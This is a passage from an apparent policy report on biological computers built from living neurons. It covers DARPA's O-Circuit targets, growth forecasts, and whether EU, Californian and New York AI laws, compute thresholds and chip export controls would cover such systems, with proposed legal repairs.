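| Game score | Over 2,200 | Over 16,000 |
| Time the skill must last without training | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Energy used by the cells | 10 milliwatt-hours a day | 10 milliwatt-hours a day |
| Chemicals the sensors must detect | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy in telling the chemicals apart | Over 70 percent | Over 90 percent |
| Drone search from up to 50 metres away | 15 minutes, one chemical | 5 minutes, two chemicals |

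Random play scores about 310, and people with two hours of practice average about 16,000, so the Phase 1 target is only 12 percent of the way from random play to human play. The memory target is more demanding. The pole-balancing organoids lost their gains during a 45-minute rest, and the target of a day is 32 times as long. Score and memory are separate targets, so a team can reach the required score without meeting the memory target.

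The energy target covers only the nutrients the cells consume. It comes from scaling the human brain's energy use down to about two million neurons, according to a question in DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026). Teams must report the power their incubators and electronics use, but there is no limit on it. A whole CL1 at its median power uses about 545 watt-hours a day, about 54,000 times the target. A team could therefore meet the target with a machine that used far more electricity than a laptop.

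A high score would also need careful interpretation. DARPA defines learning as taking in encoded information about an environment and producing goal-directed outputs that change it. A system could meet that definition even if its software did most of the computing. DARPA prefers designs that minimize conventional computing, and it requires data showing that the living part generates the system's outputs. Each team will agree with the government's testers on what those data should be. The teams should also compare their scores with those of an untrained culture. But an untrained culture is easy to outscore, and the important comparison in the Braille study was with software retrained without any cells.

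The programme aims at the right problems. It excludes neuromorphic chips and projects that mainly improve electrodes or life support, unless those projects would greatly improve learning or memory. If work begins in January 2027, the Phase 1 demonstrations will take place around April 2028 and those for Phase 2 around May 2029. Some team probably has an even chance of reaching the first score, since the bar is low and the rules allow any amount of training. The chance of reaching a human score and keeping the skill for three days seems closer to one in twenty. Even success at that would produce only a machine that plays one arcade game. The agency says that the programme "does not seek to build a brain", and it has no concrete plans yet for military use of the results.

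### What developers and sceptics expect

The Biological Computing Company has given the most specific dates, but they are hard to reconcile. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup The Biological Computing Co. raises $25M to swap out silicon* (2026) reports that the company plans to launch clusters combining neurons and silicon for cloud customers in 2027. A day earlier, its chief executive, Alex Ksendzovsky, had told Garfinkle that living networks should become part of working computer systems in five to ten years, within a "ten-to-20 year plan". Both schedules can hold only if the 2027 clusters don't depend on living cells working in real time. Tom's Hardware considered the longer schedule the realistic one, telling readers to stay tuned "for a decade or two".

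Chong of Cortical Labs told Information Age that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon" and gave no date for a generally capable system.

Outside observers are more cautious still. Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as "years or decades away" from challenging mainstream computing. Live Science's *New data center will be partially powered by human brain cells* finds no evidence that biological systems can compete with ordinary processors on large workloads such as AI training. The computer engineer Steve Furber told Live Science that scientists are far from understanding how the brain processes and stores information, and that nobody has yet found a general-purpose way to build such machines. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, finds the idea compelling but says the company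 must prove it can scale.

These are the views of founders and people journalists happened to ask. None comes from a systematic survey of experts or a question on a forecasting site, and phrases such as "years or decades" are too vague to check for accuracy later. Founders' remarks also call for some caution. NDTV's *Startup Builds Data Centres Powered By Human Brain Cells, Not Chips*, another copy of the Bloomberg story, reports Chong's remark that a CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator. A whole unit draws far more, though Chong may have meant the cells alone.

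Founders who are raising money have a strong incentive to name an early date, but even Ksendzovsky allows ten to 20 years to reach his goal of making data centres use less power. A living system that is capable in its own right would presumably take longer.

### Seventeen doublings

A common way to forecast a technology is to extend a growth curve. The largest CL1 cultures have about 800,000 neurons and a human brain has 86 billion, so the time needed to match the brain is

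T = d × log₂(86,000,000,000 / 800,000) ≈ 16.7 × d,

where d is the time each doubling takes. Starting from the end of 2026, this gives:

| Time per doubling | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8 | 2035 |
| 1 year | 17 | 2043 |
| 2 years | 33 | 2060 |

It is hard to choose which row to use. The Pong cultures of 2022 had about a million cells each, so the size of a single culture at Cortical Labs has not grown in four years. The company has added more units instead. DARPA's reference figure of two million neurons is a little more than one doubling away, and the organoid intelligence founders' target of 10 million cells is fewer than four doublings away, but neither figure comes with a growth rate.

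Adding units is easy by comparison. It would take 107,500 CL1s to hold as many neurons as a human brain. They would cost about $3.8 billion at list price, or half a percent of what the four technology companies plan to spend in 2026, and draw about 2.4 megawatts. A large company could afford this now, if Cortical Labs could make that many. But the cultures would have no synapses between them, and each could learn only about as much as one culture does today. Software could pass signals between cultures, but nobody knows what signals to send.

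Neuron count is also a poor measure of ability. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, according to DARPA, which is fewer than a CL1 holds. Yet a fly can navigate in flight, avoid a swatting hand, find food and court a mate, while cultures struggle to find food on a small grid. The fly's advantage comes from how its neurons are connected, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Giving 140,000 cultured neurons the abilities of a fly would do more to bring a capable biological computer closer than growing a billion neurons without such organisation.

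A useful forecast would extrapolate from how much performance improves as cultures get larger, with the task and training method held constant. Even three or four such measurements would be more informative than the number of neurons.

### If silicon AI continues without new limits

The forecasts below estimate the chance that, by the end of 2036, someone has a system in which living cells do most of the computing and which could cause serious harm by itself, for instance by breaking into well-defended computer networks. Nobody has the data to calculate the odds, so the figures are rough judgements, most useful for comparing one set of circumstances with another.

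If companies can keep buying as many chips as they can afford, biological computing will have to attract customers by doing some paid job better or more cheaply than software. The first such job might be controlling a robot that must learn from very few attempts. Income from that job would pay for better tissue, which could do harder jobs and bring in more income. After many rounds of this, the tissue might be able to do a wide range of work.

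The first step is the weakest. The published comparisons are with small or barely trained networks, but a customer would compare cells with the best available software, which improves every year. A company that discovered how neurons learn from so few examples would also have good reason to use the method in software, much as The Biological Computing Company does with the responses it records. Success in neuroscience could therefore widen silicon's lead. The chance of the event in these circumstances is probably below one in 200.

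A customer renewing a contract for computing work unrelated to medicine would be a reason to raise that estimate, as would a culture learning faster than the simplest suitable program in a fair test with the same inputs. The clusters planned for 2027 will also provide evidence if the company discloses whether living cells process customers' data and what happens when it removes the cells. A large investment round would be weaker evidence, because investors may be paying for drug testing or conventional software.

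### If governments limit chips or training

Strict limits on advanced chips or large training runs would raise the reward for any other way of building capable AI. For living systems to benefit, four things would have to happen:

1. The limits hold well enough that smuggled chips, older hardware and rented computers abroad cannot meet the demand.
2. Developers who cannot get what they want turn to living cells ahead of other alternatives.
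3. Larger budgets solve the problems of teaching a culture and preserving what it learns.
4. Governments leave biological systems outside the limits in the meantime.

The third step is the weakest, though the second is also doubtful. A developer facing a limit on computation has quicker options than neuroscience. At the recent pace of improvement, more efficient training could make up for a tenfold cut in computation in roughly two years. Other unusual hardware is also more developed than biological computing. Information Age reports that researchers at the University of Sydney have built a small prototype chip that computes with light and sorts medical images with 90 to 99 percent accuracy. A factory can make identical copies of the chip.

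More funding would help biological computing less than it helps silicon. A hundredfold increase would bring the known total to about $9 billion, enough to run thousands of experiments at once. But each batch of neurons takes about three months to grow, so a team that wants to study one batch before designing the next gets about four attempts a year, however much money it has. Organoids that mature at the pace of a human brain would take even longer. Limits on silicon would give people a stronger motive to solve the credit-assignment problem but wouldn't make it easier, so the chance rises only to about one in 100.

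Outsiders could see several signs that developers were turning to biological computing. AI companies with no medical business might start buying electrode arrays in bulk or hiring people who know how to grow neurons. A government cut off from advanced chips might launch its own version of O-Circuit. Funding might jump within a year or so of new limits, which would suggest that developers see biology as a substitute. A productive group might suddenly stop publishing, although companies also keep results private for ordinary commercial reasons.

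### If advanced AI speeds up biology

AI systems running on silicon could also make the science easier by proposing ways to stimulate a culture, carrying out the experiments and interpreting the recordings. Part of this is already practical. An AI agent that can write Python could use Cortical Labs' cloud service to run experiments on living neurons in Melbourne, without a robot or laboratory of its own.

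Early gains would probably come from more efficient searches for good stimulation settings. The food-seeking study tested every combination, and software that chose each new trial based on earlier results might find good settings much sooner. Discovering a general method for changing the right synapses would be harder. Researchers would then have to grow tissue with enough structure to make use of that method, and finally train the tissue and put it to use.

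Growing the tissue could delay the whole effort. An AI system might find a way to make cells mature faster, but testing it would still require waiting for cells to grow.

The last step, however, is the weakest. An AI system able to work out how living neurons learn would already be extremely capable, and its owner could copy it at once. Few people would spend years training a dish of cells to do the same work less well. By the time biological computing offered a second route to capable AI, silicon systems would have advanced much further. The remaining users of biological systems would be people who could not get access to the silicon system or who wanted a machine that nobody was monitoring. The chance is perhaps one in 50, higher than in the other circumstances because the scientific barriers might fall in this one.

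The most important sign that biological computing could matter would be a training method that works on new cultures on the first attempt, without a search for suitable settings or circuits. Other signs would be neurons that mature in days, or a skill that lasts well beyond O-Circuit's 72 hours. Heavy use of Cortical Labs' cloud service by AI agents would be an earlier but weaker sign, because the agents might be using it to study diseases.

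Limits on silicon could also coincide with AI-driven advances in biology. A rule against large new training runs would leave existing models in use, and a developer barred from training a successor could use those models for neuroscience research. That developer would have a motive to build a living system and unusually good help in doing so. Even then, the chance of a capable living system by 2036 is probably no more than one in 20, partly because training takes so long. A suitable system built by 2030 that learned at a human pace would have about as much experience in 2036 as a six-year-old.

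## Whether AI laws and compute thresholds cover biological computers

Developers could not use living cells to get around limits on silicon if the same rules covered both. A law can fail to cover a biological computer in two ways. Its definition of AI may exclude the device, or its duties for the most capable models may depend on a count of arithmetic operations that living tissue never performs. The European Union's AI Act avoids the first problem and partly addresses the second, which the laws in California and New York do not address.

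### Is a dish of neurons an AI system?

The AI Act can cover living computers under the European Commission's guidelines, although it is commonly said to ignore them. The Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's definition of an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Paragraph 13 of the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) counts quantum computers as machine-based, along with "biological or organic systems so long as they provide computational capacity".

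The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They also leave "computational capacity" undefined, and a loose reading could include animals such as guide dogs. A culture that steers an agent towards food probably provides computational capacity, but one that a drug company uses to test a medicine probably doesn't, since nobody uses its output to compute anything.

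The system must also infer how to produce its outputs. It can meet this condition through reinforcement learning, which the European Commission describes as learning by trial and error from feedback. The food-seeking cultures fit that description closely. The Braille reader qualifies more easily, because its classifier learned from labelled examples and would count as AI even without the organoids. The lamprey brainstem that once steered a robot is harder to classify, because nobody trained it, but it also doesn't fit the exclusion for systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons".

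The Act imposes few duties on a system merely because it counts as AI. It bans certain practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as safety components of products. These rules depend on what a system does, so they would apply to a culture however little it computed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that amendments adopted in May postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

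California's definition of AI is also unlikely to exclude biological computers. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) summarises the state law's definition of an AI model as a computer system that makes decisions or generates responses from the information it receives, and that can affect physical or digital surroundings. A CL1 plausibly fits, since it contains a computer and its output can control a device.

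### The EU's threshold and the routes around it

The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It imposes the heaviest duties on providers whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk".

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. A model that only plays video games doesn't qualify even at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cell culture that only plays Pong wouldn't either. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, and a model that doesn't meet these criteria still counts if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. A capable cell culture could therefore qualify even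 if its training involved no FLOP.

The rule for systemic risk, set out on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, also has more than one route:

- The model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act.

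The threshold is thus a shortcut for establishing the first condition, and a model can meet that condition without reaching the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

#### Counting operations in tissue

The Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Computers typically store such a number as a fixed-length integer scaled by an exponent. Neurons store nothing in this format. On a plain reading, living tissue therefore adds zero to the total, but any floating-point arithmetic used to train the encoder and decoder still counts.

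A provider could instead try to convert the tissue's activity into equivalent FLOP. The European Commission accepts any estimation method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent. Carlsmith's working range for the human brain spans a factor of 10,000, so no provider could honestly claim that accuracy for neurons.

One of the Commission's two suggested methods shows where the difficulty lies:

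C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training computation, N the number of processors, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of each in FLOP/s, and U the share of that speed they actually use. The guidelines work through an example with Nvidia H100 processors, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, at 50 percent use. On those figures, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days. For a set of CL1s, N and L are easy to find, but H has no agreed value.

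Providers must generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but some exceptions could matter for hybrids. Providers can leave out experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them, and much of a search for good stimulation settings might qualify. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a new one.

If a large language model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train writes private lessons for a cell culture, the computation used to write the lessons counts toward the culture's total, but the far larger amount used to train the model apparently does not. The language model would still have to meet the rules for its own size.

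#### Who would tell the Commission?

The weak point in the EU's rules is notification. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting a requirement that triggers the presumption of high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. When the Commission issued its guidelines, the only such requirements were the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and a related threshold for modified models.

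A culture that matched the most advanced AI would automatically count as a systemic risk, and its provider would immediately take on the resulting duties. But the provider would not have to report it under those requirements, so the Commission would have to find out for itself or receive an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The 2026 amendments did not change this. The European Commission's version of the Act, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks no changes to Article 51. The changes to the Act's definitions shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu concern safety components and the size of small companies.

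The Commission may revise the threshold. In February, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note that made a review of the threshold a priority and gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria and energy reporting. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to an update. These priorities make sense for conventional AI, but changing the threshold would not affect a system whose compute counts as zero FLOP. The systemic-risk criteria are the part of the law that could cover such a system.

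### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses three definitions to set its scope. A "foundation model", according to National Law Review, is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". A "frontier model" is a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law's definition of a "frontier developer" as someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model".

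A living system does not meet the second definition, so it is not a frontier model, and a developer without a frontier model is not a frontier developer. The word "integer" extends the definition to digital chips that don't use floating-point numbers, but not to cells. A neuron responds to incoming spikes through continuous changes in voltage, which are not integer arithmetic in any ordinary sense, although a lawyer could argue that a spike is a whole-number event because it either happens or doesn't.

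The first definition might also be a problem, because it is unclear whether a cell culture that learned by controlling a robot for several years would have been trained on a "broad data set". The EU's definition of a general-purpose model mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example.

California also lacks the EU's second route. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold and removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust its terms by regulation. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Known investment in the whole field of biological computing is under $100 million, so today's specialist companies would probably be exempt from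 those duties even if neural spikes counted as compute.

New York's RAISE Act originally had more flexible wording. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 counted "computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The "e.g." left room to argue that other kinds of operation also counted, but the computing for the model also had to cost more than $100 million.

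New York's governor signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The final version follows California on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It drops the "e.g." and counts only integer or floating-point operations, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. This change removed the best textual argument for covering living tissue.

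Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. If it uses the same wording to measure computing power, it has the same gap.

### Three test cases

The table applies the rules to three hypothetical systems. The first is a culture far more capable than any that exists, which can answer questions, write programs and make plans. The second is a language model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that sends some of its signals through a small culture. The third is a neuromorphic system that starts below every threshold and keeps learning after customers buy it.

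| | Capable culture | Large digital model with a culture | Neuromorphic system that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system under EU law? | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Above the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP? | No | Yes | Depends on how later learning counts |
| Can the EU designate it? | Yes, once on the market | Yes, but has no need to | Yes, if general-purpose |
| Frontier model in California and New York? | No | Yes | Depends on how later learning counts |

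#### The capable culture

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply only once someone places the model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. A company that rented out a capable cell culture over the internet would be covered, but a laboratory that kept one for its own research might not be.

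This exemption matters more for tissue than for software because a developer who can't copy a culture has less reason to sell access to it and more reason to use it privately. A culture with dangerous abilities could do harm even if it is only used privately.

#### The digital model with a living part

Adding neurons to a digital model doesn't reduce its FLOP count, so the developer of the second system has the same duties as it would without the culture. This is the right result because most of the system's ability comes from the digital part.

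The case is harder to settle if one company trains the model and another adds the living tissue. New York's law does not treat companies that only build applications on other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU has separate computation thresholds for companies that modify someone else's model, but the tissue would add nothing to the computation counted toward those thresholds either.

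The company that added the culture might therefore have few duties, even if the culture made the combination much more dangerous. So far there is little reason to expect such an increase in danger. In the Braille study, adding three organoids raised accuracy by one percentage point.

#### The system that learns in use

The EU's definition of AI expressly allows for systems that learn after release, but counting their computation is difficult.

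The EU's definition mentions only floating-point numbers, but some brain-inspired chips work with integers. IBM's NorthPole has run a language model with four-bit integer weights. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", but this doesn't make clear whether integer operations count. California's and New York's wording is broader for this hardware because it explicitly includes integers.

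It is also unclear which learning counts towards a compute threshold. California's total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's position is less clear, because the Act's recitals refer to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", while the Commission tells providers in its guidelines to monitor computation throughout the model's life.

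Suppose a company sells a million chips, and each performs 10¹⁹ countable operations a year while learning from its owner. If the chips are legally one model, a year of learning adds up to 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold. But if each chip becomes a separate model as it learns, each reaches only a millionth of the threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, further development by the provider counts as part of the same model, but other considerations apply when someone else modifies it. Because customers teach the chips in this example, the guidelines give no clear answer.

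Adding up the compute of all the chips would also exaggerate the risk unless the chips shared what they learned. For example, a million chips that had each learned the layout of one house would not together be as capable as a frontier model.

### Do thresholds fail on unusual hardware?

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* calls compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems because the tasks these systems run use few FLOP. Its main evidence is a test in which 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter language model. The cards produced about 73 times as many tokens (short pieces of text) per joule as an H100, which took about 2.5 times as long per token.

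But this compares the cost of running a finished model, whereas the legal thresholds count the computation used to train it. For large language models of the usual kind, the European Commission gives the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. If a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens, the total would be 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, whether it later ran on NorthPole or an H100.

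The argument is stronger for systems that do all their learning on unusual hardware, because they may have no conventional training run to count. The nearest example so far is object recognition on Loihi 2, which still relied on a conventionally trained vision network.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim defends thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny, alongside rules on how people use AI. Developers can estimate training computation with little effort before they begin, and outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. Heim argues that the measure is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who cuts computation usually gets a less capable model.

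This is a good reply to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since later tests can clear them. It is less convincing when the complaint is that thresholds miss dangerous models, because the law may never require tests of a model that falls below the threshold. Heim's point about gaming also holds only "for a given architecture and algorithm", and a developer who switched to living tissue would change both.

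The disagreement is therefore about how likely a dangerous system is to fall below the threshold because of its hardware. Heim has the stronger case at present, since no biological or on-chip learning system is capable enough for missing it to matter. The critics have a better case about the future, especially in California and New York, where a system below the threshold cannot come under the frontier rules in any other way. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* does not discuss the EU's power to designate models, which already addresses part of its criticism.

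### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to reword the threshold. Heim recommended that the EU's threshold refer to "operations" instead of floating-point operations, so that it would not depend on one kind of arithmetic. That would cover integer-based chips. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an operation in living tissue, and even then a brain-sized system could stay below the threshold for its whole life.

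#### Energy, cost and time

The EU already allows substitutes for a FLOP count when the Commission decides whether to designate a model. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the estimated cost, duration and energy use of training.

An advantage of an energy limit is that anyone with a meter can measure energy use. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s would take about 3.9 million kilowatt-hours for the processors alone, if each draws 700 watts while running at half its peak speed. About 39,000 CL1s would use the same amount in six months. Reaching the threshold by counting neural operations would take 68 million units, so an energy limit would cover much smaller installations.

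But it would do so only because today's electronics and life support use so much power. A living system as efficient as a human brain would use less than a thousandth of the energy in the H100 example over 20 years of running. An energy limit would therefore miss efficient systems that might be capable, while covering inefficient ones that can barely find food on a grid.

Training time is also a flawed measure, because cultures learn slowly and years of training could produce very little progress. Cost is somewhat better, because a serious attempt to build a capable living system would probably be expensive. The $100 million in New York's original bill would buy about 2,860 CL1s at list price. Lawmakers writing a cost rule for biological computers would have to decide whether to count the expense of growing the cells, feeding them and replacing them when they die.

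*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* proposes two other measures. One is the energy a chip uses to produce a single output on a standard test. Loihi 2 takes about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 on a graphics processor. This is useful for comparing chips, but it says little about how dangerous a system is. The other measure is the share of a system's connections that have changed over a given period:

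weight-change ratio = connections changed / total connections.

The Loihi 2 experiment had room for 300 patterns of 1,280 weights each, so storing one new pattern would change about 0.3 percent of the 384,000 weights. An operator could tell from a sudden jump in this share that a system had changed since its last safety test. However, the method relies on the chip to flag each change, and no instrument can do that for all the synapses in a culture.

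#### Capability and designation

A capability trigger avoids the need to count computation, because it depends on what a system can do. The EU's first route for classifying a model as a systemic risk already works this way. The main disadvantage is timing, since a developer can estimate computation before training but can often measure capability only afterwards.

The EU's version also compares each model with the most advanced ones available, a standard the European Commission expects to rise as AI improves. A living system that matched today's best software by 2036 might fall well short of that year's most advanced models, even if it could help someone break into a computer network. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would cover this case better.

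Designation is more flexible, because officials can apply it to a system that nobody foresaw. *Article 52.4*, reproduced by myctrl.tools, grants this power and also lets the Commission update the annex's criteria. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, examines one possible criterion, reach. Reach would rarely identify a living system, though, because each culture can serve only a few users at a time.

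The most useful change to the EU's rules would be a duty to report highly capable systems, whatever their hardware. The Commission can add benchmarks to the systemic-risk rules without a new Act, and it could require developers to report any system that passes one, including a living system. The EU would also need to revisit the research exemption, because a reporting duty does little if it starts only when a product goes on sale.

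California and New York would need to do more. Each could let an agency designate models by their capabilities, with an exception to the $500 million revenue test for the rare small company that builds a dangerous one. California could consider this in the annual assessment that, as Latham & Watkins note, SB 53 requires of the state's Department of Technology. The change would add almost no burden while no living system qualifies. It would also cover conventional models that become dangerous with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which are likely to arrive much sooner than dangerous living systems.

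## Chip controls, supply chains and stem-cell oversight

Governments also limit AI by controlling who can buy the most powerful chips. Chip controls don't require anyone to count the operations in a training run, so they might work on systems that compute thresholds miss. They suit advanced AI chips because a few companies dominate the supply. Nvidia designs most of the processors that developers use to train large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines.

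Developers of large models also need thousands of chips running together, which makes their sites hard to hide. The 10,000 H100s that could reach the EU's threshold in about 23 days would draw seven megawatts for the processors alone, as much as several thousand homes.

### Testing the same features on living neurons

| | Advanced AI chips | Biological computers |
|---|---|---|
| Why there are few suppliers | The chips are extremely hard to make | The market is small |
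| How an owner gets more | Buys each chip | Grows more cells, but buys more electronics |
| Power use | 7 megawatts for 10,000 H100s | 23 kilowatts for 1,000 CL1s |
| Other main customers | Scientific computing | Medical research |

Biological computing has even fewer suppliers than AI chips do. Cortical Labs sells the CL1 and, like FinalSpark, rents out access to living neurons. But if a government stopped both companies from serving a well-equipped laboratory, the laboratory could probably build a simple system itself from parts on general sale.

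The cells are the hardest part to restrict. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a British report from May 2026, explains that researchers can turn adult cells from skin, hair or blood into stem cells. They can buy kits for this or order ready-made cell lines from a bank. The work is slow and can be difficult, but specialist laboratories can manage it. A laboratory with one vial of stem cells can also keep growing more and pass some to others, without returning to the supplier each time as a chip buyer must.

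Cells need a continual supply of growth media and other materials, so large orders could reveal a facility. Many laboratories grow organoids in Matrigel, a gel extracted from mouse tumours. According to the Nuffield Council, one mouse yields enough for 64 to 192 organoids. A million organoids would therefore take about 5,200 to 15,600 mice, an order that a supplier would probably notice. Smaller orders would look like ordinary medical research. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), which reports on a November 2025 meeting in California, quotes a speaker who said that hundreds of laboratories use brain organoids. Restricting their supplies would harm medicine far more than computing.

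The most advanced electrode chips are a better target for controls. Arrays with more than 20,000 electrodes need specialised chip manufacturing, but many university clean rooms could make a 64-electrode array, which has features roughly a thousand times larger than those on an AI processor. Controls on dense arrays would mainly affect future systems, because the number of electrodes doesn't limit today's experiments.

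Few people are skilled at keeping neurons alive, because it takes practice. But hundreds of laboratories teach these skills for medical reasons, and a government could hardly license everyone who learns them.

Power use is little help in finding a site. A thousand CL1s, the most that the Singapore partners are considering, would draw about 23 kilowatts, less than half the output of a typical fast charger for electric cars.

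#### Renting instead of buying

A customer who rents living neurons doesn't need to import anything. According to the Nuffield Council, FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month and does not require users to say what they plan to do. Spichak reports that Cortical Labs will run a whole experiment on a customer's behalf. FinalSpark has connected a large language model to its platform to run experiments for researchers, and its co-founder Fred Jordan says the research was similar in quality to what people would have achieved with the same tools.

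Yet rented access may be the easiest part of the field to control. The two companies already handle customers' accounts and payments, and every command passes through their systems. A government could, at little cost, require them to check customers' identities and ask what the work is for.

Cultures are also hard to copy, which helps providers control how rented ones are used. A customer can take away the recordings and any trained decoder, but whatever the cells have learned stays in the provider's building, where the provider can cut off access. By contrast, someone who trains an ordinary model on rented processors can download the weights and leave. A customer who wanted to hide their work would therefore have good reason to buy a machine instead of renting.

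### What export rules cover

The United States began restricting exports of advanced computing chips in October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rules a year later. The 2023 version rates a chip by its total processing performance:

TPP = T × b,

where T is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second and b is the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The main threshold was 4,800.

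A neural culture has no value for either T or b, so the rule does not cover it, and a compute threshold has the same gap. Like a compute threshold, though, the rule would still constrain a hybrid that got its ability from a large artificial network, because the hybrid would need chips that the rule restricts.

#### The entry for "neural computers"

An older rule looks more promising. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Entry 4A004 of its control list has included "neural computers" and optical computers for decades. The British, EU and American lists have the same entry.

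Under the definition, a neural computer is a computing device built or adapted to "mimic the behaviour" of one or more neurons. Its hardware must also be able to change the strength and number of connections between its computing components, based on earlier data.

The second part fits a learning culture of neurons rather well, since neurons strengthen, weaken, form and lose connections in response to stimulation. But the entry probably doesn't cover living tissue, because the first part says "mimic", which most naturally means imitation by something other than a neuron. A licensing official could reply that the controlled item is the whole machine, and that engineers designed the CL1 to use the behaviour of neurons. The entry better fits a chip such as Loihi 2, which changes its connections as it learns.

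Two definitions in the military section of the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) also fail to cover cultured human neurons. The section defines a digital computer as equipment that processes data using stored instructions that can change. Under a technical note, a physical change in wiring or interconnections doesn't count as changing the instructions, but a culture learns through such physical changes. The section defines biological agents as pathogens or toxins selected or modified to cause harm, which excludes ordinary human neurons. The small conventional computer inside a CL1 would count as a digital computer, as would any laptop.

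According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), goods that are subject to US export regulations but not on the control list fall into a residual category, EAR99. Exporters can usually ship these goods without a licence, except to embargoed countries or for certain military uses. Those exceptions could stop a particular sale even if no entry on the list mentions living neurons. But US rules might not apply to a CL1, because its maker, Cortical Labs, is Australian and manufactures in Malaysia. Australia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Malaysia, which does not, has its own law on strategic trade.

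Governments can extend these lists to hardware that isn't yet very useful. For example, the EU added controls on quantum computers in 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). Adding "or that use living neurons" to the definition of a neural computer would be simple, but the entry sets no minimum performance level, so the change could require export licences for machines that only test drugs. To exempt those machines, officials would need either a way to measure what a neuron culture can do or a reliable way to check how buyers use it.

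#### International agreements

Chips are also central to some proposals for international control of AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. This would give countries a strong reason to regulate conventional AI, but no comparable reason to regulate computing with living neurons unless the agency required it for certification. Such a requirement could be effective because a country with a biological programme would still want chips for other uses.

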